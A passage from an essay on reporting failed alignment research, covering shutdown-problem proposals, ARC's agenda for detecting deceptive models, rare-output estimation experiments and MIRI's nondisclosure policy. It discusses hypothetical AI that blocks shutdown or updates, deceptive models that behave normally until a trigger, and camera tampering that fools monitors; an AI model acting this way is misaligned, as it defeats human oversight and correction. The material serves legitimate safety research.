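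Hudson also criticised the other repairs. She thought Holtman's approach had problems when an agent's model of the world includes the agent itself, and that Thornley's could reduce performance. Her own guarantee has limits too. For example, it gives the agent no strict reason to avoid blocking an update when blocking has no downside for the agent. The natural latents proof also looked sound until two people spent about 20 hours on it, so it seems wise to wait for similar checks before calling the shutdown problem solved.

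### Disputes about the conditions

Other researchers disagree with the conditions themselves. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposed giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which deliberately breaks condition 3. If such a system escaped human control, it would press its own button and stop. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent of this kind might behave badly to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson replied that this problem isn't so serious.

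Conitzer (2026) explored a similar proposal in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and gave another reason for caution: the system might make major changes to the world to ensure that nothing could prevent its shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also dropped the ban on causing a press, since people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if it is about to cause a catastrophe. He limited the problem to such situations because he wanted to know how far it supports the claim that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He concluded that Thornley's theorems and the less formal arguments need substantial further assumptions to support this claim. He also thought the proposed solutions make agents considerably less useful. In his version, the agent that builds the arm has done nothing wrong by pressing its own button. Removing an arm that would have pressed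 the button could still be a failure if the agent was heading for a catastrophe.

A few papers cite the work for more than it can support. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2015 paper for the claim that building a stably indifferent agent "remains an unsolved design problem". That may be true, but a paper from 2015 can't show what was unsolved eleven years later. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites corrigibility research as showing that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, and argues for external controls. External controls may well be sensible, but the 2015 paper showed only that one construction fails, and Thornley's theorems apply only to agents that meet his conditions. A dated sentence on exactly what the result covers won't prevent every misreading, but it lets a careful reader check later claims against it.

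### What "this did not work" leaves out

Suppose Soares and colleagues had written only, "We tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch by adjusting its utility function. This did not work." A later researcher would learn that capable people had tried and given up, which is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

If "Corrigibility" had reported only that its approach failed, Holtman couldn't have compared his correction with the one in the paper. Thornley would have had to take the failure on trust or rediscover it himself. Another researcher might have spent months on a fixed shutdown reward without knowing whether it had already been tried. A more cautious reader might have given up on every form of compensation. Goldstein and Robinson would have had no stated condition to reject.

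The report needn't be nine pages long to be useful. An author who had found only the coin problem could put it in a quick take:

> I hoped an agent would leave its off switch alone if being switched off were worth as much to it as staying on, so that it never gained by causing or preventing a press. I tried giving it, after a press, the reward it would expect given no press. This fails. Say it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 for tails, and it can build an arm that presses the switch on tails. Then "no press" implies heads, so with the arm it gets 10 points however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. I think any reward calculated "given no press" has this problem, but I haven't proved that. Giving the agent what the same toss would have earned without the press seems to fix this example. I haven't checked what happens if the agent builds other agents.

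A researcher who can't find the step that fails can still report the last version that seemed to work and the case that made them abandon it. A reader may be able to use those to find the failing step.

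## What should a research-agenda post say, and how can its failure be reported?

Soares and colleagues could show exactly where their off-switch construction broke because they had written down a formula. Researchers who write an agenda have usually committed to much less. If the first two years go badly, they can say that the problems are harder than expected, replace one problem with another, and still claim to be following the same agenda.

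### What an agenda is for

Writing an agenda makes researchers explain how the lemma they are currently working on is supposed to help with AI alignment. Many researchers never do this, though it is a good way to notice a missing step.

Newcomers can use an agenda to find something to work on. *MAD Agenda* is one person's plan for studying how to detect when an AI system behaves normally for abnormal reasons. It defines the problem, reviews what others have tried, and invites people near Boston to get in touch. It also lists mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress, and a newcomer could start on one without accepting the rest of the plan.

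Funders have to decide before there are any results, so an agenda may be most of the evidence they have. Outsiders often see only a summary of it. For example, Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a yearly survey of technical AI safety, reduces a research programme to a theory of change, some names, a staff of one to ten and a list of outputs.

A research agenda is harder to refute than a theorem, which a single counterexample can refute. A critic has to show that one of the agenda's steps is impossible or that the steps together wouldn't produce anything useful, and slow progress doesn't prove either. Many authors also expect to fail. If they give their plan a 15% chance of success, its failure is what they predicted, so readers can only judge them on the steps along the way.

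### ARC's plan in 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group founded by Paul Christiano, has an agenda that one can follow from an early statement to a detailed public attack. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which carries a warning that it is informal and unpolished, begins with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, and ARC wanted a way to tell them apart. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

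ARC's idea was to explain why the model normally predicts a diamond, then check whether that explanation also covers a new case. The explanation would be a heuristic argument, which gives a reasoned best guess without proving it. Mathematicians use one for twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Around one million, roughly one number in 14 is prime. If a number and the one two above it were prime independently of each other, about one such pair in 190 would be twin primes. The same estimate for larger numbers suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it. A better version of the argument accounts for the fact that the two events aren't independent, since adding two to an odd number gives another odd number.

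ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from December 2022, divided the plan into three steps:

1. Define heuristic arguments mathematically, so that "explanation" has an exact meaning.
2. Find explanations of a model's important behaviour that are specific enough to separate a safe diamond from a tampered camera.
3. Check whether a particular instance of the behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

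ARC thought all three were very difficult. It had some intuition that the first and third were possible and expected significant progress within six months, by mid-2023. It had no simple explanation for why the second should work, and named it as the main technical risk.

ARC hoped that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model it explains. A computer could then search for the explanation while training the model, adjusting both a little at a time. ARC immediately gave a counterexample to the simplest form of this idea. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replied that such a pattern matters only if it turns up often, in which case a search that takes no more computation than running the game should find it. It admitted that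 it had neither a strong argument for the general claim nor a compelling counterexample.

Few agenda posts are this frank. Still, ARC planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on the second step, because it's easier to look for explanations after defining them. That is sensible, but it left the riskiest step largely untested while work on the other two went ahead. ARC also listed several "consolation prizes" if the second step failed, such as a precise goal for interpretability research. These might well be valuable, but they also mean that the agenda could continue even if its riskiest step failed.

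### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, joined ARC in October 2023 and soon volunteered to write public accounts of its plans. He kept putting this off because he could never describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best, and he blames himself for much of ARC's silence. By the time he left in January 2025, he expected his understanding of the agenda only to get worse, so he published a three-part series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). ARC supported the writing and announced the series on its blog.

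Matolcsi worried most about brute facts, meaning facts accepted without further explanation. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and there is nothing more to explain inside the model. ARC has to accept some facts of this kind. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to", a deceptive model passes. Matolcsi knew of no good rule for deciding which facts to accept.

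ARC planned to use a scoring rule to choose what was worth explaining within a fixed computing budget. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A program rewarded for deep explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. The program should therefore explain only what the model itself has learned, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define what that includes.

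Other agents cause a similar problem. People explain why a shop has food by saying that competent staff want to fill the shelves, and an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera will probably need similar steps. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

He also questioned the agenda's underlying belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The Hadamard conjecture, about grids of plus and minus ones, can be stated briefly, and most mathematicians expect it to be true. ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason why it would be true and couldn't find one.

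Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan roughly a 0% chance, while his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%. Most of his objections were that ARC needed something enormous and had almost none of it, not that the plan was impossible. That criticism is fair, but it can go out of date. To his credit, he also wrote that he would be impressed by a single method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks.

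### What ARC's researchers replied

One ARC researcher praised the series and defended the work more modestly, arguing that a formal theory of heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the full plan changed. Matolcsi asked for a use that didn't depend on solving the problem of brute facts. After thinking about it and talking to others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right that any realistic alignment application would depend on solving it. The researcher still wanted to work on formal explanations first, but now thought both problems deserved some attention in parallel.

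In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC wrote a second reply. They said that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts, and that Matolcsi was right to find this alarming. ARC had since decided that its methods must explain everything that follows from computation alone. Only facts about the outside world, like what people type into a chatbot, could come from observation. So ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent, and do it more accurately than by playing out games.

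The same researcher thought ARC no longer had to decide what was worth explaining. One explanation, about as large as the model, would cover everything the model had learned, and extra computing time would handle unstructured details. They admitted that this made the agenda look far more ambitious. But ARC could no longer excuse a failure by calling the unexplained part a brute fact.

That is a much better position to argue with than the one Matolcsi described, though it doesn't show that the thing can be done. Matolcsi replied only that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage. The weakness of a former insider's criticism is that the agenda keeps changing after the critic leaves, and few outsiders know enough to continue the argument.

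### Was it the agenda or the critic?

In a separate quick take, *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi corrected his series, in which he had written that he became sceptical by the time he left. In fact he had been very sceptical from the start. He had told himself that either his colleagues would convince him, or he would show that the agenda didn't work and free them to do something else.

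Six months in, the arguments were going in circles. Two months later, visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He stayed for another seven months, by his own account largely out of cowardice. He was bad at coding, thought the few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety looked even less promising than ARC, and feared he would find nothing else to do. While writing the series, he felt "intense shame" at the thought of readers asking why he had worked on something he considered doomed.

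Matolcsi wrote that either the research direction was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood the basics after more than a year. An ARC colleague disputed the word "basics", saying that his objections lay several layers deep in the argument. Matolcsi answered that friends with no background reached them within minutes. When he explained that ARC wanted to estimate probabilities only as well as the model itself could, they would ask what that meant, and he had no answer. He also couldn't explain how ARC would avoid false alarms when an AI delegated work, or what sort of mathematical object a heuristic argument was. Christiano and Xu always gave him answers that sounded convincing, but he could never reproduce them afterwards.

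Readers can't settle this from Matolcsi's testimony alone, but they can check whether ARC has answered the three questions, because a sound agenda should eventually produce written answers that a mathematician can repeat. ARC's record since then is mixed. It has replaced "as well as the model knows" with a standard that people can test. It has said what an explanation must do but hasn't specified a language for writing one. Matolcsi's confusion about false alarms now looks justified, since one of ARC's own researchers wrote in 2026 that he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how that part would work.

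### An experiment that went against the agenda

In reply to the quick take, someone asked Matolcsi about a paper that seemed to show ARC's approach getting results. The paper is about low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could run this model on millions of ordinary inputs without finding out that its behavior would change.

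Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a harmless version of the problem in which they could find the right answer by brute force. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. For each kind, they asked how often a model would rank a particular token, or piece of text, as the most likely to come next. They treated the frequencies from about 4.3 billion runs as the true values, and picked 256 tokens per kind of input with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rarest of these would have appeared only about four times, so their "true" values are rough.

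Each method then had 65,536 runs to estimate the same frequencies. With that budget, a one-in-100,000 token turns up less than once on average, so simple counting usually gives zero. Wu and Hilton compared two better approaches:

- Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the rare token, uses them more often, and corrects for having done so. In the same way, someone could load a die to roll a six half the time and count each six as a third of a six.
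- Activation extrapolation records numbers inside the model and extends their pattern to cases nobody has seen. The version closest to ARC's ideas splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes they are independent. Pairing every recorded value of one part with every value of the other turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion imaginary ones.

They scored an estimate q of a true frequency p with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems right for a safety test.

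Both approaches beat simple counting, but importance sampling, the baseline, beat activation extrapolation, the method ARC's agenda had inspired. Matolcsi therefore told the questioner that the paper was a negative result for the agenda. He added that these first experiments were far from conclusive, but that nobody should count them as evidence in ARC's favour.

That reading is fair if the conclusion stays narrow, because the models were tiny and ARC's method did extract some information that counting missed. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found faults in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token and returns zero. Activation extrapolation assumes its two parts are independent, but they are only uncorrelated, so it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.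 This explanation is more useful to a theorist than the ranking because it identifies an independence assumption that fails in language models. It remains open whether a better heuristic argument could correct for that, as one does with twin primes.

### ARC's programme in 2026

Neyman (2025) acknowledged in *Competing with sampling*, a progress report from inside ARC, that the group previously had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its methods were good enough. ARC had since adopted one, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a method given a network's internals and a suitable explanation should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time.

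Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Its probability is one in a billion billion, so random testing would take about a billion billion runs to produce it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

ARC also requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't managed to define exactly. Roughly, the method may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a machine has 1,024 settings and a lamp that lights on all 100 settings someone has tried. Random testing suggests that the lamp always lights. With no other grounds for expecting light, a mechanistic estimate would count only the 100 known cases, so it would be that the lamp lights on about 10% of settings. That is far too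 low if the lamp always lights, but ARC believes there would then be a short explanation that the estimator could use. The caution makes sense when a model may have learned to behave well only in tests.

The principle as first stated had an embarrassing gap, since the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. Neyman reported both this and the fix, which requires one explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

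By the end of 2025 ARC had methods that matched sampling on some random mathematical problems, and it believed it had one for networks with random weights. It had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026 it opened the problem to everyone through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, described in ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest, ARC's methods beat sampling for very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The contest uses random networks, but AIcrowd says the real goal is trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard". AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the deadline for second-phase entries.

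A public score makes progress easy to see, but it doesn't encourage people to report what failed. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods used, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own and that almost all of those had no public description. Another entrant published a list of 69 rejected ideas and suggested that it might be more useful than the program they entered.

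Compared with the plan of December 2022, the position looks roughly like this:

| Step in 2022 | What ARC expected | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define heuristic arguments | Significant progress in six months | No general formal language, but a testable standard for estimates |
| Find explanations | The main technical risk | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Check whether a case fits its explanation | Significant progress in six months | No precise conjecture, and mostly on the back burner |

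The last two entries rely on a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, who was speaking for himself. He wrote that good toy examples for the second step would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". So the forecast for the third step was too optimistic, and the second step was as risky as ARC had thought. The new standard is progress in one respect, because ARC can now fail it. But so far ARC has met it mainly for networks that have learned nothing, where Matolcsi's worries matter least.

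### Wentworth revises his own plan

John Wentworth, whose work on natural latents contained the faulty proof, instead publishes updates to his own agenda, usually around the end of the year. In "The Plan", from December 2021, he planned to first clear up basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better-than-even chance of working in time.

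In his 2022 update he shared a private estimate that the plan would take about eight years, three for the main concepts and five to make the theory work in practice. Readers could hold him to this estimate, and he thought progress was on schedule. By the 2023 version he had dropped the commitment to human values as the target. He now wanted to understand an AI's internal concepts first and then look among them for a suitable goal, because nobody yet knows what those concepts will be.

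The 2024 update described a failed attempt by Wentworth and David Lorell to go straight from natural latents to a working image editor. They had spent a few months on it, knowing it was a long shot. Someone reading only their theory posts could easily have missed that they had tried.

These updates were much easier for Wentworth to publish than the series was for Matolcsi. He didn't have to leave a job or contradict his colleagues, and because he wrote on a regular schedule, he could report a disappointing year in that year's post. The drawback is that he assesses his own progress, partly by gut feeling. An author can sincerely report being on schedule while relying on a result that is wrong, as Wentworth and Lorell did for two months in 2025. It would help to have an outside reader check each update against the previous year's promises.

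### What to write down in advance

A stranger should be able to tell whether a milestone has been reached. ARC's "significant progress" in 2022 didn't meet this standard, but "more accurate than sampling on wide random networks" does. The researcher who wants to define world models could promise that by June she will have a definition that excludes thermostats and includes people, and a theorem about agents that see everything around them. If she has only the definition by then, readers will be able to see that she delivered the first part and not the second.

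She should also name the riskiest step and say when she will first test it. The riskiest is probably the last one, finding world models in neural networks, and she could spend three years on theory before she gets there. Instead, she could spend two weeks at the start on a network small enough to examine by hand and see whether her rough definition picks out anything. A failure there wouldn't force her to abandon the agenda, but it might change which theorems she tries to prove.

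Conditions for giving up are harder to set, because researchers seldom find a clean impossibility proof. When Matolcsi joined ARC, his rough condition was that he would either be convinced or prove his colleagues wrong. Neither happened, and with no deadline he stayed for 15 months. A limit on effort works better. Our theorist could write that if every definition she has tried after six months still includes thermostats or excludes people, she will stop and publish the list of definitions. The condition also makes stopping less shameful, since she'll be doing what she said she would.

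Finally, the post should give a date for a review and preferably name someone who has agreed to read it. The review can go through the original steps and mark each as done, failed for a stated reason, replaced, or never tried. The last two are easy to confuse, because an author may replace a step before testing it. That step is still open, and someone else may want to try it. If the author has lost confidence in the agenda without finding an error, they can list the questions they couldn't answer, as Matolcsi did.

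All of this can fit on one page. Including it would also help an agenda look less like the thin essays that the Alignment Journal rejects. If the plan has been abandoned by the review date, other people's lists of dropped agendas may record that it ended, but the author knows why and should add the reason to the original post.

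## Why do so many failed approaches go unreported?

Nobody knows how many theorists have dropped an approach without telling anyone, and it isn't obvious that their silence does much harm. The Alignment Journal is a new journal for foundational and conceptual work. A reader asked one of its editors whether it would accept papers based on their experimental design, before the results were known, and the editor replied that this was probably a low priority. The editor expected publication bias to be less of a problem in conceptual topics than in experimental psychology or economics, but wanted to hear from anyone who thought it was a big problem in alignment.

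### Does silence make the literature wrong?

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals choose what to publish based on the results. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a drug that does nothing, with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one will get a positive result. If only that one publishes, readers see evidence that the drug works, and they can't discover the error by studying the paper more closely.

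If 20 people try to prove a false conjecture, and each has a 5% chance of making a mistake without noticing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them ends up with a "proof". So selection can put false theorems into circulation too. But a reader can find the mistake by checking the proof, as Gillen and Harwood did with natural latents, without knowing anything about the other 19 attempts. Selection also doesn't make a true theorem false, so the editor seems to be right about theorems.

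Informal arguments have less protection against selective reporting than drug trials do. An author might try a new definition of a world model on ten cases, find that it gives sensible answers in four, and write about only those four. Readers can still test the definition on their own cases, which is much easier than repeating a drug trial.

Unreported failures distort people's sense of what others have tried. A newcomer who finds three published successes can't tell whether they came from four attempts or forty, which suggest very different odds for the next attempt. The newcomer also can't know to avoid an approach if nobody has reported that it failed. A note written after the failure would help, but registering the study in advance wouldn't help much, because a theorist rarely knows beforehand which lemma will fail.

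### What would a report save?

Suppose five people each have a 20% chance of spending three months on the same dead end. On average, one of them will pursue it, so the expected loss is three months, or 13 weeks. If a report would prevent a quarter of that loss, it would save a little over three weeks. Writing it takes a week, so the field has a net gain of about two weeks.

These numbers are invented, and changing any one of them can reverse the result:

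| Assumption | Weeks saved | Weeks spent | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.25 | 1 | +2.25 |
| Only one other person might try it | 0.65 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Each person has a 5% chance of trying it | 0.81 | 1 | −0.19 |
| The report prevents 5% of the loss | 0.65 | 1 | −0.35 |
| The dead end takes three weeks, not three months | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| The report takes four weeks to write | 3.25 | 4 | −0.75 |
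| 200 people also spend half an hour reading it | 3.25 | 3.5 | −0.25 |

The fourth row is probably the most worrying. A report only helps someone who finds it before starting work, recognises their own idea in the author's vocabulary, and believes the explanation. The 2022 discussion of wireheading traps repeated an objection that had been public for three years.

Researchers do duplicate each other's work, as happened with the natural latents conjecture. But that problem was well known and had a bounty, while a researcher's private hunch about the meaning of "agency" may interest no one else.

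A short note avoids most of these difficulties. If it takes an hour and prevents only 1% of the expected loss, it still saves about five hours. An author who can't justify spending a week writing up a failed approach can therefore often justify a quick take.

The calculation also assumes that the approach really is a dead end. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that it works and the author missed how. The report deters a quarter of a person on average, so if anyone who tried the approach would have succeeded, the report has a 2.5% chance of preventing a solution. That risk outweighs the gain of 2.25 weeks if the solution is worth more than 90 weeks of work, as a solution to a serious alignment problem surely would be. This is another reason for a report to state which step failed, so that readers can judge for themselves whether the idea is hopeless.

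Even when reporting a failed approach saves more time than it takes, the benefit goes to other people. An author might spend a week writing a report that saves strangers three weeks of work, and will probably never hear from the person who read it and chose another topic.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, asked 11,069 researchers about null results. Of these, 1,489 had produced such results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried to. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* lists their concerns about journal publication. The last column below is a guess at how far each concern applies to a theorist who works alone and posts on a forum.

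| Concern | Share of the 1,489 | Would it apply to the theorist? |
|---|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept null results | 69% | Hardly, though moderators may reject a first post |
| Not knowing which journal to choose | 52% | Hardly |
| Co-authors or the research group would object | 25% | Rarely |
| Peers may think less of me | 21% | Yes |
| It takes too much time | 20% | Yes |
| Nobody will cover the cost of publishing | 19% | No, but nobody may pay for the writing either |
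| Embarrassment, or feeling like a failure | 16% | Yes |
| Harm to my career | 13% | Yes, mainly through future grants |
| My institution or funder forbids it | 9% | Rarely |

Forums remove the two most common obstacles, so theorists ought to report failures more often than laboratory scientists do. If they don't, the most likely reasons are lack of time and embarrassment, and both may be bigger problems in conceptual work. An experimenter with a null result already has the data and knows what the paper will look like, but a theorist who has spent eight months on definitions that failed still has to work out why, just when the next idea has become much more interesting.

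Embarrassment is also more personal for theorists. An experimenter can attribute a null result to nature, but a theorist whose definition fails on a simple case like a thermostat may feel that any clever person would have seen the problem in an afternoon. Matolcsi felt something like this about his time at ARC, even though he had colleagues who respected his work.

Researchers who had published null results reported fewer bad consequences than the others feared. Of these 1,228 researchers, 8% said that peers viewed them negatively, 7% felt like failures and 6% saw harm to their careers. Each figure is less than half the percentage in the table for the matching fear. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because people with the most to lose may have chosen not to publish.

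Journals were also more welcoming than people expected. Of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mostly on null results, 58% said a journal accepted their latest one. But this figure counts final outcomes, and some authors had tried several journals first. A medical researcher in Denmark described two years of submissions, followed by changes that made the paper sound less negative. Springer Nature also has a commercial interest in more submissions, and people who care about null results were probably more willing to answer its survey.

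A physicist's group at an American government institute published a negative result in its fourth-choice journal, where colleagues didn't notice it. The physicist says "the idea we disproved is continually described as plausible but untested," a problem that any forum author might recognise.

### When the next grant depends on the last one

Independent researchers avoid several of the pressures on academics, such as promotion committees that count citations and laboratory heads who would rather forget a failed project. But an academic with a permanent job still gets paid after a project fails, while a researcher on a six-month grant may need to convince a funder within weeks that they deserve another grant.

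If an approach fails in the fifth month of a six-month grant, the researcher has about four weeks left and needs most of them to find a new idea and write an application. Spending one of those weeks writing up the failure can seem hard to justify. If the grant has already run out, they would have to do it unpaid.

The researcher may also fear that a funder will search for their name and find an essay about how their last project went wrong. Another American physicist in the Springer Nature survey published a paper showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. The physicist reported losing a grant as a result and called the effect on their career "entirely negative", even though the paper is now well cited. However, the physicist was criticising someone else's method, which probably makes more enemies than criticising one's own.

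Hiding the failure also hurts this researcher. Someone without a degree in the subject, a supervisor or a publication list has few other ways to show that they can think. A clear account of why a definition fails shows that they can state a problem, find a counterexample and stop when they should, whereas six months with no output gives a funder little to judge them by. A funder who punishes honest failures will get vague progress reports instead, but an applicant can't know in advance which funders understand this.

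Researchers are safest if they also put their research agenda's stopping condition in the grant application, so that a list of failed definitions counts as a result, and set aside the final week to write it up.

### Grants for negative write-ups

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post written during a research training programme, considers paying for reports of failed approaches. It begins with a larger idea, a register where researchers would describe experiments in advance, linked to a journal that guaranteed to publish whatever they found. Other researchers could then avoid repeating work. Automated researchers might also be able to read thousands of small negative results that no person would have time for.

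The author then argued against the register. It would need support from researchers who already had better places to publish, and take up the time of the people best qualified to review it. Readers also learn almost nothing about a technique from a failed experiment unless they trust whoever ran it, so somebody would have to keep out incompetent work. Organisers would probably leave dangerous research out of the register, and a novice might notice the gaps and fill them in. The author concluded that the register didn't seem like a very good idea and preferred two less demanding steps: respected researchers could speak up for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

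The post is about experiments, but small grants may suit theory better, because the recipient's competence is less of a worry when readers can check a counterexample themselves. On the assumptions in the calculation above, paying for one week of work would save other people more than three weeks.

A grant-maker would still need to avoid paying for write-ups of failures that nobody else was going to repeat. It could ask applicants for two sentences on what broke and who might otherwise try the same thing. Those sentences would already be most of a quick take. If applying takes two days and reviewing takes one, the overhead on a five-day grant is 60%. Adding a paid week to the end of existing grants would avoid nearly all of this overhead, because the funder would already know the project.

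None of this helps when researchers have decided on principle not to publish.

### MIRI closes its doors

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018). The institute would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a programme it had begun the year before to find new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for good solutions. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, produces systems that are hard to understand. MIRI hoped to find an alternative that would be just as general but transparent from the start. Unlike its earlier theoretical work, this programme involved writing software to test ideas.

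One reason for secrecy was that an idea about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations safer without making them faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop systems that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, so it preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

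The worry also inhibited researchers' thinking. They knew that an idea might prove dangerous years later, so they tended to avoid it before they had fully formed it. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. Soares admitted that some of the fears looked silly on reflection, but the new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and consider its hazards later, before making it public.

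He had more ordinary reasons too. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-confused thoughts takes time. He had often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the point, so he doubted that outsiders were getting much from them. He compared the situation to that of the physicist Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, so that most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations.

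The last argument is weaker than it looks. Maxwell worked out his equations by reading Faraday, as Soares himself says, and he wasn't a member of Faraday's laboratory. If Faraday had kept his notes private until they were tidy, Maxwell, who tidied them, might never have seen them. Most readers will get nothing from an institute's rough notes, but its staff can't easily identify the one who will benefit.

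### Objections to the policy

Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and outsiders would be unable to build on its results. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely it was that someone else would waste time rediscovering it.

One reader of the announcement planned to write a dissertation on limited forms of agency, including corrigibility, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights. Another pointed out that future recruits were probably still students who wanted to read MIRI's work to find out whether they could do it. This reader suggested posting rough scraps once MIRI was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would put up with the mess.

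A third reader criticised MIRI's use of the word "optimisation". In machine learning it usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. The reader thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. MIRI was about to receive less criticism of this kind. Whether or not the reader was right, a closed group that shares a vocabulary is badly placed to notice such a problem.

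Others defended the policy. One person said that biosecurity researchers face the same difficulty, since discussing how to prevent an attack can suggest one, but agreed that having to separate what one thinks from what one may say is a real drawback.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent group to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step might be useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. But the community would get that data only if MIRI later reported what had happened.

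### What MIRI said afterwards

The policy was only a default, and MIRI made a public exception for Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 and continued to post his research. In 2020, for example, he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. His case shows that MIRI could employ someone who worked in public, but it isn't much of a test of secrecy, because he mostly studied systems trained in the ordinary way, while the closed programme was looking for an alternative to them.

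In 2018 Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon." In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI said that the effort had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. MIRI deserves credit for saying so plainly, because few outsiders could have known about the failure if MIRI had moved on without reporting it.

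But the update gave only a conclusion, without the kind of technical explanation that made "Corrigibility" useful. Readers can't tell whether the researchers found an obstacle that would stop anyone seeking a transparent alternative to gradient descent, or just found that a few particular designs didn't work.

MIRI may have had good reasons to say no more. A design that fails at alignment can still contain an idea that makes AI more capable, and explaining the failure properly might have taken months. But researchers can briefly describe a difficulty without revealing the design, so that others know to expect it. To take an invented example, they could write, "Whenever we made a component powerful enough to be useful, we could no longer read it, and we think this is because it had to store too many exceptions."

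Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure. The research was a long shot by MIRI's own account, and it might have failed just as completely in public. An outsider might have found the main problem in the first year, or MIRI might have spent that year answering people who had misunderstood the work.

If a theorist working alone copied the policy, nobody else would hear the idea. A lone theorist who is worried about a hazard can describe the idea in general terms to one trusted researcher and ask for a second opinion before deciding to keep quiet.

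### Lists of abandoned agendas

When researchers don't announce that a line of work has ended, other people can try to keep track. Gavin, who helped compile a 2023 index of alignment research, complained when introducing it that the field had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, or of "what is abandoned and why". The index became a yearly series called the shallow reviews, and its compilers began listing work that had ended under "Graveyard".

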